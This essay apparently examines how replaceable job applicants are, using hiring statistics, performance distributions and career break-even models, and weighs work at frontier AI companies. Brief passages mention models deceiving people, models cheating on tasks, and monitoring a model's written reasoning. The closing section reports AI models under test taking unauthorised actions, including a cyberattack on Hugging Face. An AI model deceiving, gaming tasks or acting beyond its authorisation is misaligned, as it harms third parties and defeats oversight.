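Suppose 100 people apply for a job, the average applicant's work would be worth 100 units, and the employer can see exactly how good each applicant is. To show how a heavy tail affects replaceability, the table gives the expected value of the best and second-best applicants' work under four distributions. The lognormal distribution has the same spread as physicists' career citations.

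| Distribution of performance | Best of 100 | Second best | Gap as a share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 20 | 150 | 143 | 5% |
| Exponential | 519 | 419 | 19% |
| Lognormal, as for scientists' citations | 650 | 458 | 29% |
| Pareto, tail index 2 | 887 | 444 | 50% |

In a normal distribution, the best of 100 people is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean and the second best 2.15, a gap of 0.36 standard deviations, or about 7 points here. In an exponential distribution, the expected gap between the best and second best equals the mean, which is 100, and the best of 100 people is on average 5.19 times the mean. In a Pareto distribution with tail index α, the expected value of the second best is 1 − 1/α times that of the best, or half when α is 2.

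The 50 percent figure compares averages over many hiring rounds, and a few rounds with an extraordinary candidate raise the average for the best applicant, so the gap in a typical round is smaller. Even with this very heavy tail, the runner-up would be worth at least 71 percent as much as the best applicant in half of all rounds.

The gap in the first row is small partly because a standard deviation of 20 is modest, close to the figure for mail carriers in the table of real jobs above. For jobs such as physician or attorney, Daniel and Todd report a standard deviation of about 48 percent of the mean. If performance in those jobs were normally distributed, which it doesn't appear to be, the gap would be about 8 percent. Unless the distribution has a long tail, the top two candidates are close together even when people differ widely, because a pool of 100 usually includes several excellent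 ones.

A bigger pool narrows the gap under some distributions but not others. In 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds* (2019), raising the number of applicants from 100 to 1,000 lowers the expected gap from 5 percent to about 3.5 percent in the normal case and from 19 to 13 percent in the exponential case. In the Pareto case it stays at 50 percent however many people apply. The article responds to readers who see no point in applying for a popular job because somebody equally suitable must already have applied, and whether they are right depends on the distribution.

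Since nobody knows which distribution applies to AI safety, it makes sense to average over the possibilities. Someone who thinks performance has a one in four chance of following a Pareto distribution and a three in four chance of following a normal one should expect a gap of about 16 percent. Daniel and Todd similarly say that uncertainty should move us towards acting as if performance were heavy-tailed, "but not all the way".

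### When the employer ranks people imperfectly

Real employers rely on interviews, tests and references, which predict job performance only roughly. Psychologists measure the accuracy of a hiring method by its selection validity, which is the correlation between candidates' scores and their later performance in the job. A method with a validity of 1 would rank candidates perfectly, and one with a validity of 0 would do no better than choosing at random.

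Suppose scores and performance are both normally distributed, and the test's validity is 0.4. The top scorer among 100 applicants is still 2.51 standard deviations above average on the test, but her expected performance is only 0.4 × 2.51, or about one standard deviation, above average. With a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, she should perform at about 120 and the runner-up at about 117. The expected gap has fallen from 7 points to 3, or from 5 percent of the top candidate's value to a little over 2 percent. The top scorer would outperform the runner-up only about 54 percent of the time.

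A validity of 0.4 is realistic for a good hiring method. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, compare current validity estimates with those psychologists had used since 1998. The last column of the table multiplies each current estimate by the 7-point gap.

| Hiring method | 1998 estimate | Current estimate | Expected gap in points |
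|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 3.0 |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.48 | 0.40 | 2.9 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 2.4 |
| Test of general mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 | 2.2 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 1.4 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.5 |

In a structured interview, the employer typically asks every candidate the same questions and scores the answers the same way. A work sample is a trial task. For example, an employer might ask Ruth to write a small test for a model. Employers can improve on any single method by combining several. Across combinations of one to five common methods, the average validity is 0.47, which corresponds to a gap of 3.4 points.

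Most of the current estimates are lower because researchers used to adjust their results upwards by too much. They can often measure job performance only for people who were hired. If the employer used the test to choose those people, their scores vary less than those of all applicants, which makes the test look less accurate than it is, so researchers raise the correlation to compensate. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that researchers had based the size of this adjustment on studies that tested applicants, but applied it to all studies, about 80 percent of which tested existing employees. If an employer hires the better-scoring half of applicants on a test, the right adjustment raises the measured correlation by 67 percent. If it originally hired people in some other way, the right adjustment is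 usually below 10 percent.

Not everyone accepts the new figures. When Sackett and colleagues couldn't estimate the right adjustment, they made none, which they called conservative estimation. Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025) call for a different approach in *The need for "considered estimation" versus "conservative estimation"*. Another critic thinks the new method involves too many subjective decisions and makes tests of mental ability look worse than they are. The dispute matters a lot to employers choosing between tests, but not to Ruth, because the expected gap would be 3.7 points instead of 3 if structured interviews had the old validity of 0.51.

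Some employers can predict job performance much better than others. Structured interviews have an average validity of 0.42, but in about one setting in ten it is below 0.18. Job knowledge tests and work samples suit people who already have the relevant skills, so they are less useful for junior posts where people learn on the job. A small nonprofit that relies on a friendly conversation and a CV may have almost no idea which of its two finalists would do better. One commenter on hiring in effective altruism suspected that running the same process five times might produce three or four different top picks.

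Imperfect selection also narrows the gap when performance is heavy-tailed. In the lognormal case, if the employer's scores have a correlation of 0.4 with the logarithm of performance, the top scorer's expected value falls from 650 to about 227, and the runner-up's from 458 to about 199. The expected gap falls from 29 percent to 12 percent. The 20 percent gap in the example of Ruth and Daniel would require either a correlation of nearly 0.7, which is well above the average for any method in the table, or a heavier tail than that of physicists' citations.

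The gap can still be large in a particular case. Ruth may have built exactly the kind of test the nonprofit needs, while Daniel has only read about such tests. An employer can learn much more from a record like that than from an interview score. Finalists can also ask how close the decision was, and sometimes they will learn that there was no acceptable second candidate.

### The same premise, two conclusions

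If performance is heavy-tailed and employers can partly predict it, an outstanding candidate is hard to replace. A researcher who would achieve twice as much as the next-best candidate should not turn down a job because 99 others applied for it. Worrying about replaceability could easily keep her out of the job where she would do the most good.

But few applicants are outstanding, and a heavy tail makes them a smaller part of the pool. In the Pareto example, a few people at the top pull the average up to 100, so three quarters of applicants fall below it. The median applicant is worth 71, less than a tenth as much as the best. If the best researchers are worth ten times as much as others, most people who try research will achieve less than the average suggests, so the tenfold gap alone doesn't show that research is a good career for a particular person.

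A heavy tail also does little to make anyone below the top few hard to replace. With a tail index of 2, the best of 100 applicants is on average twice as good as the second, but the gap between one applicant and the next shrinks quickly further down the ranking.

| Position among 100 applicants | Gap to the next person, as a share of this person's value |
|---|---|
| First | 50% |
| Second | 25% |
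| Fifth | 10% |
| Tenth | 5% |
| Fiftieth | 1% |

Suppose an organisation hires the ten best applicants. If the tenth declines, it hires the eleventh, who is worth only 5 percent less. The first is worth more than five times as much as the tenth, so if she declines and the other nine accept, the organisation still hires the eleventh but loses most of what the first would have achieved. The same hiring round can therefore include one person who is nearly irreplaceable and another whose decision hardly matters.

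Before applying, people have little idea which of these positions they are in. Reading about heavy tails doesn't help them find out, because all 100 applicants can read the same article and at most one of them is the best. Confidence is a poor guide too, since some very able people underrate themselves and others overrate themselves. Without special evidence about her ability, an applicant in a pool of 100 should put her chance of being the best at about 1 percent. An offer makes this much more likely, but if the selection process has a validity of 0.4, the offer is still weak evidence that she is better than the runner-up.

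Doing similar work gives better evidence. Someone who has spent six months on safety research, and whose colleagues have started using her methods, knows more about her ability than an interviewer can learn in an hour. A long record matters most in fields where luck strongly affects each result. One successful paper or one rejected application shows little.

Heavy tails also raise the value of the runner-up, who in the Pareto example is worth half as much as the best applicant but more than four times as much as an average one. If Ruth is the best and takes the job, another organisation may gain Daniel, an excellent engineer. The work she gives up may also be more valuable, because someone exceptional at testing AI models is probably very good at other kinds of engineering. So even a large lead over Daniel isn't enough to show that she should take the job.

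## Why employers struggle to hire while applicants struggle to be hired

How much better Ruth would be at the job than Daniel hardly matters if the nonprofit would rather leave the post empty than hire him. AI safety organisations often say they can't find the people they need, which suggests this could happen fairly often. But hundreds of people apply for many of their vacancies, so it seems there should always be someone else to hire. The wider effective altruism movement faced the same puzzle in 2019.

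### What employers say they lack

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) reviews about three years of posts and documents on hiring in the field, along with a few interviews and some unpublished data. It reports shortages in most kinds of work, mainly of experienced people.

| Kind of work | Harder to find | Easier to find |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | Senior researchers, research managers, security specialists | Junior researchers from training programmes |
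| Policy and governance | People who know both the technology and policy, experienced political operators | Applicants for policy fellowships |
| Operations | Heads of operations, chiefs of staff | Finance and legal staff from outside the field |
| Fieldbuilding (recruiting, training and placing people) | People who know the field's organisations and strategy well | Organisers of university groups, though most want to do research |
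| Grantmaking | People with long professional experience | Junior grantmakers |

For senior operations jobs, organisations want experienced people who are committed to the field's aims, but they mostly find committed beginners or experienced people who don't share those aims. This fits the older survey, in which leaders in effective altruism valued hiring their first choice over their second far more for senior posts than for junior ones.

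The evidence is uneven. The most thorough public study of hiring in AI governance dates from 2023, and the evidence for the shortage of founders and leaders is anecdotal. The evidence of demand for security skills is stronger, since nearly half the jobs at AI companies on 80,000 Hours' job board required them.

Two organisations that train newcomers reported in spring 2026 that research vacancies often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies often attract zero to five qualified ones, even when hundreds apply. They based this on their own hiring and on conversations with about 30 leaders in the field. They were also about to launch a programme for these hard-to-fill jobs, so they had some incentive to report a shortage.

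### How hard it is to get in

Many newcomers start with a fellowship, a training programme that usually lasts a few months. One of the best known, MATS, pairs early-career researchers with mentors. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, applications to MATS rose roughly twentyfold in three years, and getting in is now nearly as hard as getting into Harvard. The field's technical staff only doubled in the three years to September 2025.

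*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants. Even so, it forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete one in 2026, about twice as many as worked full time in the field in September 2025. Some people complete more than one fellowship, so the number of new job seekers is smaller.

MATS reports that 80 percent of participants from before 2025 later worked in AI safety, and that 10 percent founded an organisation in the field. They faced less competition for jobs than someone finishing now, and other fellowships may place fewer of their graduates. These figures also exclude rejected applicants.

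Experienced professionals also struggle to get hired. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 people trying to enter the field, who had 15 years of experience on average, and 7 organisation leaders and recruiters. One organisation received 670 applications for one special-projects job. One candidate for a job managing a small team went through eight stages over eight months, including eight hours of work tests. Most of the candidates came forward after an earlier article about the field's hiring problems, so the sample probably overrepresents frustrated people.

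### Many applicants, few acceptable ones

To judge whether the nonprofit would fill the post without her, Ruth needs to know how many other applicants it would accept, which matters much more than how many apply. If an average of two others meet the nonprofit's standard, and suitable people turn up independently of one another, there is a 14 percent chance that nobody else is suitable. That chance rises to 37 percent if the average is one and falls below 1 percent if the average is five. A post with 500 applicants can therefore easily stay empty if, on average, only one in 500 is good enough.

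The shortage of senior people makes a senior post more likely to stay empty if the first choice declines. If a manager declines, other posts may also go unfilled, since a good head of operations can allow an organisation to hire several more researchers. The same shortage makes many junior posts less likely to stay empty. Beginners need supervision, so an organisation with few experienced researchers can take on only a few beginners and tends to choose those who can work alone. More people then compete for each junior post, and a runner-up is usually available.

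Training programmes widen this difference. About 20 research fellowships produce over 2,000 graduates a year, while roughly seven programmes for other kinds of work produce around 300. A declined research post is therefore less likely to stay empty than a declined post in operations or management. Some policy posts are also more likely to stay empty because they have further requirements, such as living in Washington or Brussels, holding the right citizenship or having a security clearance.

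Assessing applicants carefully takes a lot of time. At 30 seconds per CV, 670 applications take under six hours to read, but at five minutes each they take 56. Some applicants now use AI to tailor their CVs so closely to the job that they can't discuss the experience they list. One organisation found that people with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled. An employer that overlooks good people has fewer acceptable candidates to fall back on. But an employer that has assessed applicants carefully usually has a shortlist, so it can quickly offer the job to Daniel if Ruth declines. Daniel is less likely to still be available after an eight-month process.

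Employers can save time by hiring people they already know. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for his own team, told Transformer that this was "just so much easier" than assessing a stranger. Some recruiters also look for familiarity with the community's events, programmes and vocabulary. A public health worker with more than 20 years' experience, mostly in government, had heard from several people that former government employees are too rigid for AI work. A commenter on *AI safety is maturing* called this preference for insiders a form of tribalism typical of young communities. The preference shrinks the pool of people an employer will accept, so a post is more likely to stay empty even if several rejected applicants could have done the job.

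High standards have the same effect. Many research fellowships take fewer people than they have room for, despite rejecting more than 97 percent of applicants. If someone turns down one of these places, it might well stay empty.

### What a long vacancy means

An employer's claim that it can't find anyone reflects its own standards as well as the applicants. Some organisations say openly that they would rather leave a post empty than hire the wrong person, and this can be reasonable. Suppose Daniel would do work worth 60 a year for a nonprofit, which expects to find someone whose work is worth 100 a year within six months. Over three years, hiring Daniel now would produce 180, while waiting six months for the other person would produce 250. Waiting is better unless the search takes more than about 14 months.

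If Ruth's work is also worth 100 a year, she would add 120 over three years compared with hiring Daniel at once. But if the nonprofit would otherwise wait six months and find someone as good as her, she would add only 50. So she may make less difference in a post that has been open for a long time, provided the employer is right that someone better than Daniel will come along.

The employer may be wrong about this. *New talent is coming to AI safety* argues that organisations underestimate the harm of leaving a post empty for months, especially if they expect advanced AI soon. A commenter who had worked in financial services said that companies there treat hiring mistakes as a normal part of business and see unfilled posts as the bigger risk. AI safety organisations reply that a bad hire can do real harm. That is more plausible for a small team with sensitive information than for a large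 company. Ruth can ask the nonprofit how long it has been looking and what it would do if the post were still open in six months.

### When a career move breaks even

Many people have to decide whether to leave a job before they know if anyone will hire them. Dan MacKinlay analysed this decision in *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone* (2025). His example is Alice, a software engineer in her mid-thirties who donates about 10 percent of her income and has saved enough to spend six months looking for AI safety work. Her decision depends on five quantities:

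- p: the chance that any one application succeeds.
- λ: the number of jobs she can apply for per year.
- c: the cost to her of a year spent searching, including lost pay.
- S: how much more the new job is worth to her per year than the old one, counting pay, donations and impact in dollars.
- ρ: her discount rate, which is higher if she cares less about later years, for example because she expects advanced AI soon.

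While she searches, Alice can expect pλ offers per year. An offer is worth S/ρ, because a gain of S every year, discounted at the rate ρ, adds up to S/ρ. The search is therefore worthwhile if pλS/ρ is greater than c, which gives a break-even chance of success per application:

p* = cρ ÷ (λS)

Her savings don't appear in this formula. If she can search for up to ℓ years, the expected value of the whole attempt is:

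(pλS/ρ − c) × (1 − e^(−(pλ + ρ)ℓ)) ÷ (pλ + ρ)

Only the first bracket can be negative, so a longer search makes a good gamble better and a bad one worse.

Searching costs Alice $50,000 a year, or $25,000 for a failed six-month attempt. If she succeeds, she gives up $78,000 a year in pay and donations. Suppose she values her work in the new job at $100,000 a year, so S is $22,000. Suppose also that she applies for 24 jobs a year and uses a discount rate of one third, which is roughly like planning three years ahead. She then breaks even if each application has a 3.2 percent chance of success.

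| Chance of success per application | Chance of a job within six months | Expected value of the attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | −$15,000 |
| 3.2% | 32% | $0 |
| 6.3% | 53% | $16,000 |

Even at the break-even point, Alice will probably fail. Advisers can therefore be right to recommend a move that usually fails, as long as the people they advise know the odds.

The break-even chance depends heavily on how she values her work in the new job, which nobody can measure well. If she values it at $90,000 instead of $100,000, S falls from $22,000 to $12,000 and the break-even chance nearly doubles, to 5.8 percent.

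Her actual chance is just as hard to estimate. If all 670 applicants for the special-projects job were equally likely to get it, each had a 0.15 percent chance, far below break-even. But another hiring manager routinely found at least 20 people per round who seemed qualified to go straight to the next stage. Among 20 equally good candidates, each would have a 5 percent chance, which is above break-even. So the number of applicants matters less to Alice than whether employers would take her seriously.

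The formula also assumes that each application is an independent attempt, which MacKinlay considers optimistic. Someone who doesn't suit one employer probably doesn't suit the next. Suppose Alice is equally likely to have a 6.3 percent chance at each job or no chance at any of them. Her average chance is still 3.2 percent, but she now loses about $3,400 in expectation by trying. She could reduce this loss by stopping early if the first few employers show no interest. The model also assumes she can return to her old job if she fails, and ignores job satisfaction and risk aversion.

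### What one more applicant adds

So far, Alice has counted everything she would achieve in the new job without accounting for the applicant she would displace. To estimate her counterfactual impact, MacKinlay assumes a fixed number of posts and more applicants than posts, so that every post gets filled. Each applicant's impact is a random draw from the same distribution. Applicants don't know their own impact in advance, but employers know everyone's exactly and always hire the best.

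Her expected impact from applying is then how much one more applicant improves the group of people who get jobs. She adds nothing if she isn't hired, so we can divide this amount by her chance of being hired to find what she adds if she is.

If applicants' impact follows an exponential distribution, the average gap in impact between the people who get jobs and the person they displace equals the average impact of all applicants, however many there are. In such a distribution, the people above a cut-off exceed it by the same amount on average, wherever the cut-off is. More competition therefore raises the standard of the people who get jobs and the person they displace by the same amount.

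The result is different under a Fréchet distribution, which has a heavy tail like the Pareto distribution's. Its shape parameter α works like the tail index, so lower values mean heavier tails. The value a successful applicant adds grows roughly in proportion to n^(1/α), where n is the number of applicants. Beating a thousand people is much stronger evidence of exceptional ability than beating ten, and the runner-up is further behind.

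The table shows both cases for a single post when the average applicant's work is worth 100.

| Applicants | Chance of getting the post | Exponential: gain if she gets it | Exponential: expected gain from applying | Fréchet, α = 2: gain if she gets it | Fréchet, α = 2: expected gain from applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 100 | 10 | 162 | 16 |
| 100 | 1% | 100 | 1 | 501 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 0.1 | 1,582 | 1.6 |

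Even with a heavy tail, the expected gain from applying falls as the pool grows, because the chance of being hired falls faster than the value of being hired rises. A crowded field can therefore be a good choice for someone who already has an offer but a poor one for someone who hasn't applied yet.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that employers rank people perfectly. Real employers rank them only roughly, so the true gains are smaller than those in the table.

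The model assumes that every post gets filled, so it understates Alice's impact when the organisation would find nobody acceptable without her. In that case, she adds the full value of her work. The model therefore describes popular research posts better than senior operations jobs that attract only two or three suitable people.

### How many people should try

MacKinlay also works out how many applicants would be best for the field. He leaves out Alice's lost pay, because she bears it herself, but includes the $18,000 a year she would otherwise donate. A failed six-month attempt therefore costs the field $9,000. Since the number of posts is fixed, each extra applicant means one more failed attempt. More applicants help the field until the expected gain from one more, summed over future years, falls to the cost of a failed attempt.

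Suppose there are ten posts, the average applicant's work is worth $50,000 a year, and the discount rate is again one third. The best number of applicants is about 180, or 18 per post, if the value of their work follows an exponential distribution. It is about 1,000 under a Fréchet distribution with α = 2, and about 24,000 with α = 1.5. The three distributions have the same average and differ only in how exceptional the best people are.

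If everyone sent 12 applications, as Alice does in six months, 670 applications per post would mean about 56 people per post. This is three times the best number in the exponential case, but a little over half the best number in the Fréchet case with α at 2. The 670 applications were also for one popular job, and many people apply without leaving their current work, so the field loses very little when they do. Nobody has measured how ability is distributed among the field's applicants, so we can't say whether there are too many.

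MacKinlay suspects that there are too many applicants. In one heavy-tailed case, he calculates that the best pool would contain about 30,000 people, but that people would keep entering until there were more than 400,000. A revised version gives about 11,600 and 178,000. He thinks this happens because applicants give up too little by trying. One more application is worthwhile for Alice if its expected impact is at least $690 a year, but the field loses $18,000 a year in donations while she searches.

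This comparison seems mistaken, because the $690 is for a single application and the $18,000 is for a full year of lost donations. A failed six-month attempt costs Alice $25,000 and the field $9,000. The expected impact would have to reach about $8,300 a year to justify her cost, but only about $2,800 a year to justify the field's. If she counted only her counterfactual impact and valued it as highly as her own money, she should give up sooner than would be best for the field.

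Too many people may still try if they credit themselves with all the work they would do in the job. Suppose 100 people apply for one post, and the value of the work each would do in a year follows an exponential distribution with an average of $50,000. The successful applicant would do work worth about $259,000 a year, but the runner-up would have done work worth $209,000, so the successful applicant adds only $50,000. Someone who overlooks this will overestimate her impact about fivefold and may enter the field when she would do more good by staying in her current job.

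MacKinlay advises someone like Alice to donate unless talent is very heavy-tailed and she has reason to think she is exceptional. In the exponential case, the new job has to add more than $78,000 a year to make up for her lost pay and donations. His advice makes sense for a well-paid donor competing for popular jobs. A recent graduate gives up much less, and an experienced manager applying for a post that has attracted nobody suitable has a good chance of adding much more.

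One reader donated only to animal welfare, which he considered the most important issue, but thought he was better suited to working on AI safety. To decide whether to change careers, he would have to weigh the donations animal welfare would lose against the work he could do on AI safety. MacKinlay replied that measuring everything in dollars had hidden this problem. He added that he had learned from the exercise that, when planning his own career, he hadn't thought enough about who else would do the work.

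### What failed moves cost

At least three of the people interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting families. Most reported spending hundreds of hours on applications, courses and conferences. Seven had come to feel unable to continue. Three had received career-transition grants or paid fellowships, but much of the other entry-level work is unpaid or poorly paid, which favours people with savings.

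Hiring also takes up the time of applicants who never had much chance. If 500 people each spend four hours applying for a job, the 499 who don't get it spend 1,996 hours. Even if 90 percent of the applications are careless AI-written ones, the serious candidates still spend 200 hours. Most receive little or no feedback, so they can't tell whether they were close or should give up. *An AI safety career switch postmortem* describes how its author, after a government summer internship and a master's degree, applied to every government job that sounded related to technology policy.

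The effort isn't always wasted. Five of the 18 professionals had started their own projects, including consultancies, and three more were considering it. One of them worried that this would produce many disconnected projects when promising existing ones needed help to grow, but also thought that trying many things at once might be the best strategy available.

Better information would prevent some failures. MacKinlay wants employers to publish how many people reach each stage of hiring and to tell candidates roughly where they ranked. He also suggests that people apply for a grant before they quit their jobs, and treat a refusal as a reason to stay. But one person who made the transition said the grants are opaque and hard to navigate from outside. If so, a refusal is weaker evidence than his advice implies.

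The cheapest test is to apply while still employed. If Ruth keeps her hospital job and applies in the evenings, the search might cost her the equivalent of $5,000 a year instead of $50,000. With Alice's other numbers, her break-even chance per application would fall from 3.2 percent to 0.3 percent. She would also learn whether employers take her seriously before giving up anything she couldn't get back.

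## The same argument applied to jobs at AI companies

Suppose Ruth also has two offers from a company that builds frontier AI (the most capable models of the day), one to join its safety team and one to help train its next, larger model. Hundreds of people applied for each job, so a friend tells her that someone else would do either one if she didn't. This might make the safety job seem less worthwhile, since the team would manage without her, and the training job less troubling, since the company would build the model anyway. 80,000 Hours rejected both inferences in 2015, but it was thinking mainly of charities and banks.

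### What a company wouldn't do without a safety team

Neel Nanda leads a Google DeepMind team that studies what happens inside AI models. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he used to doubt that safety staff could change much. He had assumed that if a safety measure would make the company money, somebody was probably already working on it, and if it wouldn't, nobody would allow it. He now thinks this was badly wrong, because companies are "not efficient markets internally".

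Companies generally have nobody whose whole job is to look for useful things that everyone else has missed, whereas many people in a stock market do nothing but look for mispriced shares. Machine-learning engineers are busy and tend to fix the problems they can see today, which Nanda considers reasonable in many contexts. But safety problems can be subtle and slow to fix, so somebody has to start early. He says that without a safety team, many measures that nobody opposes, including some that colleagues would welcome, would come very late or never.

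The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that a company would pay for any safety work that improved its product. Nanda replied that the company would do so in a hurry, once the problem was blocking a launch. The standard fix is to train the model on more examples of good behaviour. This often works, but he doesn't expect it to stop a model from deceiving people. Other methods, such as monitoring the reasoning a model writes before it answers, need work well in advance because engineers have to make them cheap to run, keep them from interrupting ordinary users, and fit them into code that many teams share.

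This argument supports having a safety team more than it supports Ruth joining one. If she turns the offer down, the team will probably hire the runner-up, and most of the work Nanda describes will still happen. She adds more if the job is hard to fill, or if she would start something the runner-up wouldn't. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) says some safety jobs are hard to fill. Individuals can also matter a good deal. Nanda, for example, joined DeepMind as an ordinary researcher and took over the team a few months later, when its leader stepped down.

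### Which company to join

A company with few safety staff has more safety work left to do, and the person it would hire for a safety job instead of Ruth may not care much about catastrophic risks. Ruth might therefore do more good at a company that takes safety less seriously, but only if the company uses her work.

When Wiblin asked which kind of company to choose, Nanda answered "somewhere in the middle". He wants every frontier company to have an excellent safety team, but he thinks many people would achieve little at a company that is less interested in safety. In his view, the people who could do well there know how to get things done in a large organisation, find their own opportunities, and can work contentedly with people they disagree with. They also think independently. Nanda finds this hard himself, and he advises anyone who is no better at it to stay away from such companies.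 He suggests that those who do join start with work their colleagues also want, such as catching models that score well on a task by cheating.

When Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy to help Anthropic design the character of its model Claude, one objection was that Anthropic already employs too many of the field's best people, who might do more good if they were spread out. Carlsmith called this a real concern but went anyway, because he thought Anthropic was a notably better place for his project.

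### Whether technical staff can steer a company

Some people join an AI company to change its decisions from inside. Wiblin asked Nanda about the doubts of Beth Barnes, who runs METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. As Wiblin summarised her view, influencing management takes a specialist who talks to everyone involved and builds agreement, while researchers spend most of their time on research and may lack those skills. Nanda saw some truth in this but said that most people who improve safety at DeepMind don't work that way. A few senior people deal with the rest of the company, and the researchers support them with evidence that a technique works or with finished code, which is easy for the company to accept.

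In her own interview with 80,000 Hours, Barnes said that the record of people trying to change beliefs inside these companies "looks pretty bad", because so many gave up and left. She accepted three reasons for joining: a real talent for internal politics, a plan to build safety measures into the company's own systems, and the courage to blow the whistle. She thought most general alignment research would be better done elsewhere, since outsiders can share it more easily and companies are more willing to adopt work that doesn't come from a competitor.

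Nanda works for an AI company and Barnes runs an organisation that recruits from the same pool of people, so each has some interest in the answer. Neither counted successes and failures. People who resign are easier to notice than people who win an argument in a meeting, so the record may be better than Barnes thinks. Still, both want newcomers to have a more definite plan than being a good influence. As an engineer, Ruth could plausibly build safety measures, but she probably won't redirect the company just by talking to colleagues.

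### Testing the excuse

The training job is different. 80,000 Hours last substantially updated its review of jobs at AI companies in August 2024, drawing on three surveys of people it regards as experts. It says the overwhelming majority of jobs at frontier companies, including those in sales, fundraising and human resources, speed up progress towards AI powerful enough to transform the world, which leaves less time to make it safe. It recommends avoiding them unless you trust the leadership enough to feel very good about the company's overall effect.

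Training larger models probably speeds up AI progress the most, while adapting finished models for customers contributes less. Faster progress might also reduce some risks. If research slowed while the supply of computing power kept growing, progress could later come in a more dangerous rush. A company that moves faster might also keep less careful ones from entering the field, provided it really is more responsible than they are.

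Suppose Ruth nevertheless concludes that the training job is harmful. She might excuse taking it on the grounds that someone else would do it anyway. 80,000 Hours replies that an offer is evidence she would do the work better than the next person, and so do more harm. This reply is weak on its own, because companies rank candidates so roughly that the expected gap between the two may be only a few percent. What happens to the next person usually matters more.

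The formula for the net effect of taking a job also covers harmful jobs, if harm counts as a negative number. Suppose Ruth would do 100 units of harm in the job, and Omar, who would take it if she declined, would do 80. Her work at the hospital is worth 40. The table shows the net effect if she accepts.

| What Omar does if he isn't hired | Post would stay empty without Ruth | 50 percent chance of filling it | Certain to fill it |
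|---|---|---|---|
| Similar work at a rival, doing 70 units of harm | −140 | −135 | −130 |
| Nothing that matters either way | −140 | −100 | −60 |
| Useful work outside AI, worth 30 | −140 | −85 | −30 |

An engineer who doesn't get one training job may well take another, so the top row is probably the most realistic. 80,000 Hours takes the high salaries and fast hiring at these companies as signs that they are short of talent, so a rival company would probably want to hire Omar too.

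The excuse works best in the bottom right corner, where the company would certainly hire Omar and he would otherwise do something useful. Even there, Ruth does net harm because she leaves the hospital. If her work at the hospital were worth nothing, she would do 10 units of good by keeping Omar out of the job. So the excuse can hold in principle, but she would need to know a lot about Omar to rely on it.

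Even after a discount for replaceability, half of a lot of harm is still a lot, as 80,000 Hours wrote in 2015. If Todd's range of 0.2 to 0.8 extra jobs per newcomer holds for AI companies, a thousand engineers who refuse to work on larger models would reduce the number of jobs by 200 to 800. Each engineer might reasonably expect to be replaced, but the company would not replace all of them.

### One more among thousands

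People also use neglectedness to excuse taking jobs at AI companies. 80,000 Hours quotes an anonymous adviser who pointed out that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in 2021. One more researcher would increase that number by 1/6,000. The adviser thought the harm from this would be much smaller than the good a safety-minded person could do later with the skills and position gained.

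A rough calculation gives the argument some support. If progress is proportional to the number of researchers, each year of work by one extra researcher among 6,000 brings AI development forward by about an hour and a half. The roughly 1,100 people in AI safety would each lose that much time, or about two months of one person's work in total. Someone who learns enough in that year could make up for the loss.

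But the result depends on whom we count. If 500 people do most of the work that determines when dangerous systems arrive, and Ruth would be one more of them, the safety field loses more than two years of one person's work for each year she works there. Governments and the public would also have less time to prepare. Ruth should also compare the job with other ways of learning the same skills. 80,000 Hours is wary of the adviser's argument because people can use it to justify unethical actions. It generally recommends building skills somewhere less harmful, though it doesn't claim the argument is never right.

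### Acting differently from the replacement

A better defence of the training job is that Ruth would behave differently from Omar. She might object to a careless launch, report a broken promise or refuse a dangerous assignment. If the company would otherwise certainly hire Omar, then in the middle row of the table, her caution would have to prevent 60 units of harm that he would have let happen for her to break even.

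It's hard to do this without also being good at the harmful part of the job. 80,000 Hours thinks criticism from a high performer is far more powerful, and advises people to spend almost all their time on the work they were hired to do. The better Ruth is at training models, the more weight her objections carry, but the faster the company also moves. One critic, who tells software engineers to refuse such jobs, says he wouldn't want humanity's future to depend on his not being too good at his work.

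She would also have to be able to leave. Pay at these companies often rewards people for staying, and until May 2024 OpenAI financially pressured departing staff to promise not to criticise it. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September 2026 over the dangers of AI, left two months before his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). His resignation post had more than 115 million views within days.

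Whoever takes over Coxon's work probably wouldn't have written that post, so this part of his impact was hard to replace. It was also hard to predict, since Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts at least four similar warnings since 2023 from more senior people, none of which spread as far. Ruth therefore can't justify taking a harmful job by assuming that her resignation letter will be widely read.

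80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* tells people at frontier companies that they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon". Its examples include Jade Leung, who moved from OpenAI to the British government's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and co-wrote the widely read forecast *AI 2027*. Both had worked on governance and policy, so their careers are little evidence of whether people should train larger models to gain influence.

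### When companies and governments say it

Companies use the excuse too. In summer 2026, AI models being tested at Anthropic and OpenAI took unauthorised actions in the real world, including a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. That September, Fortune (2026) quoted a researcher who said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. The same week, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the country couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

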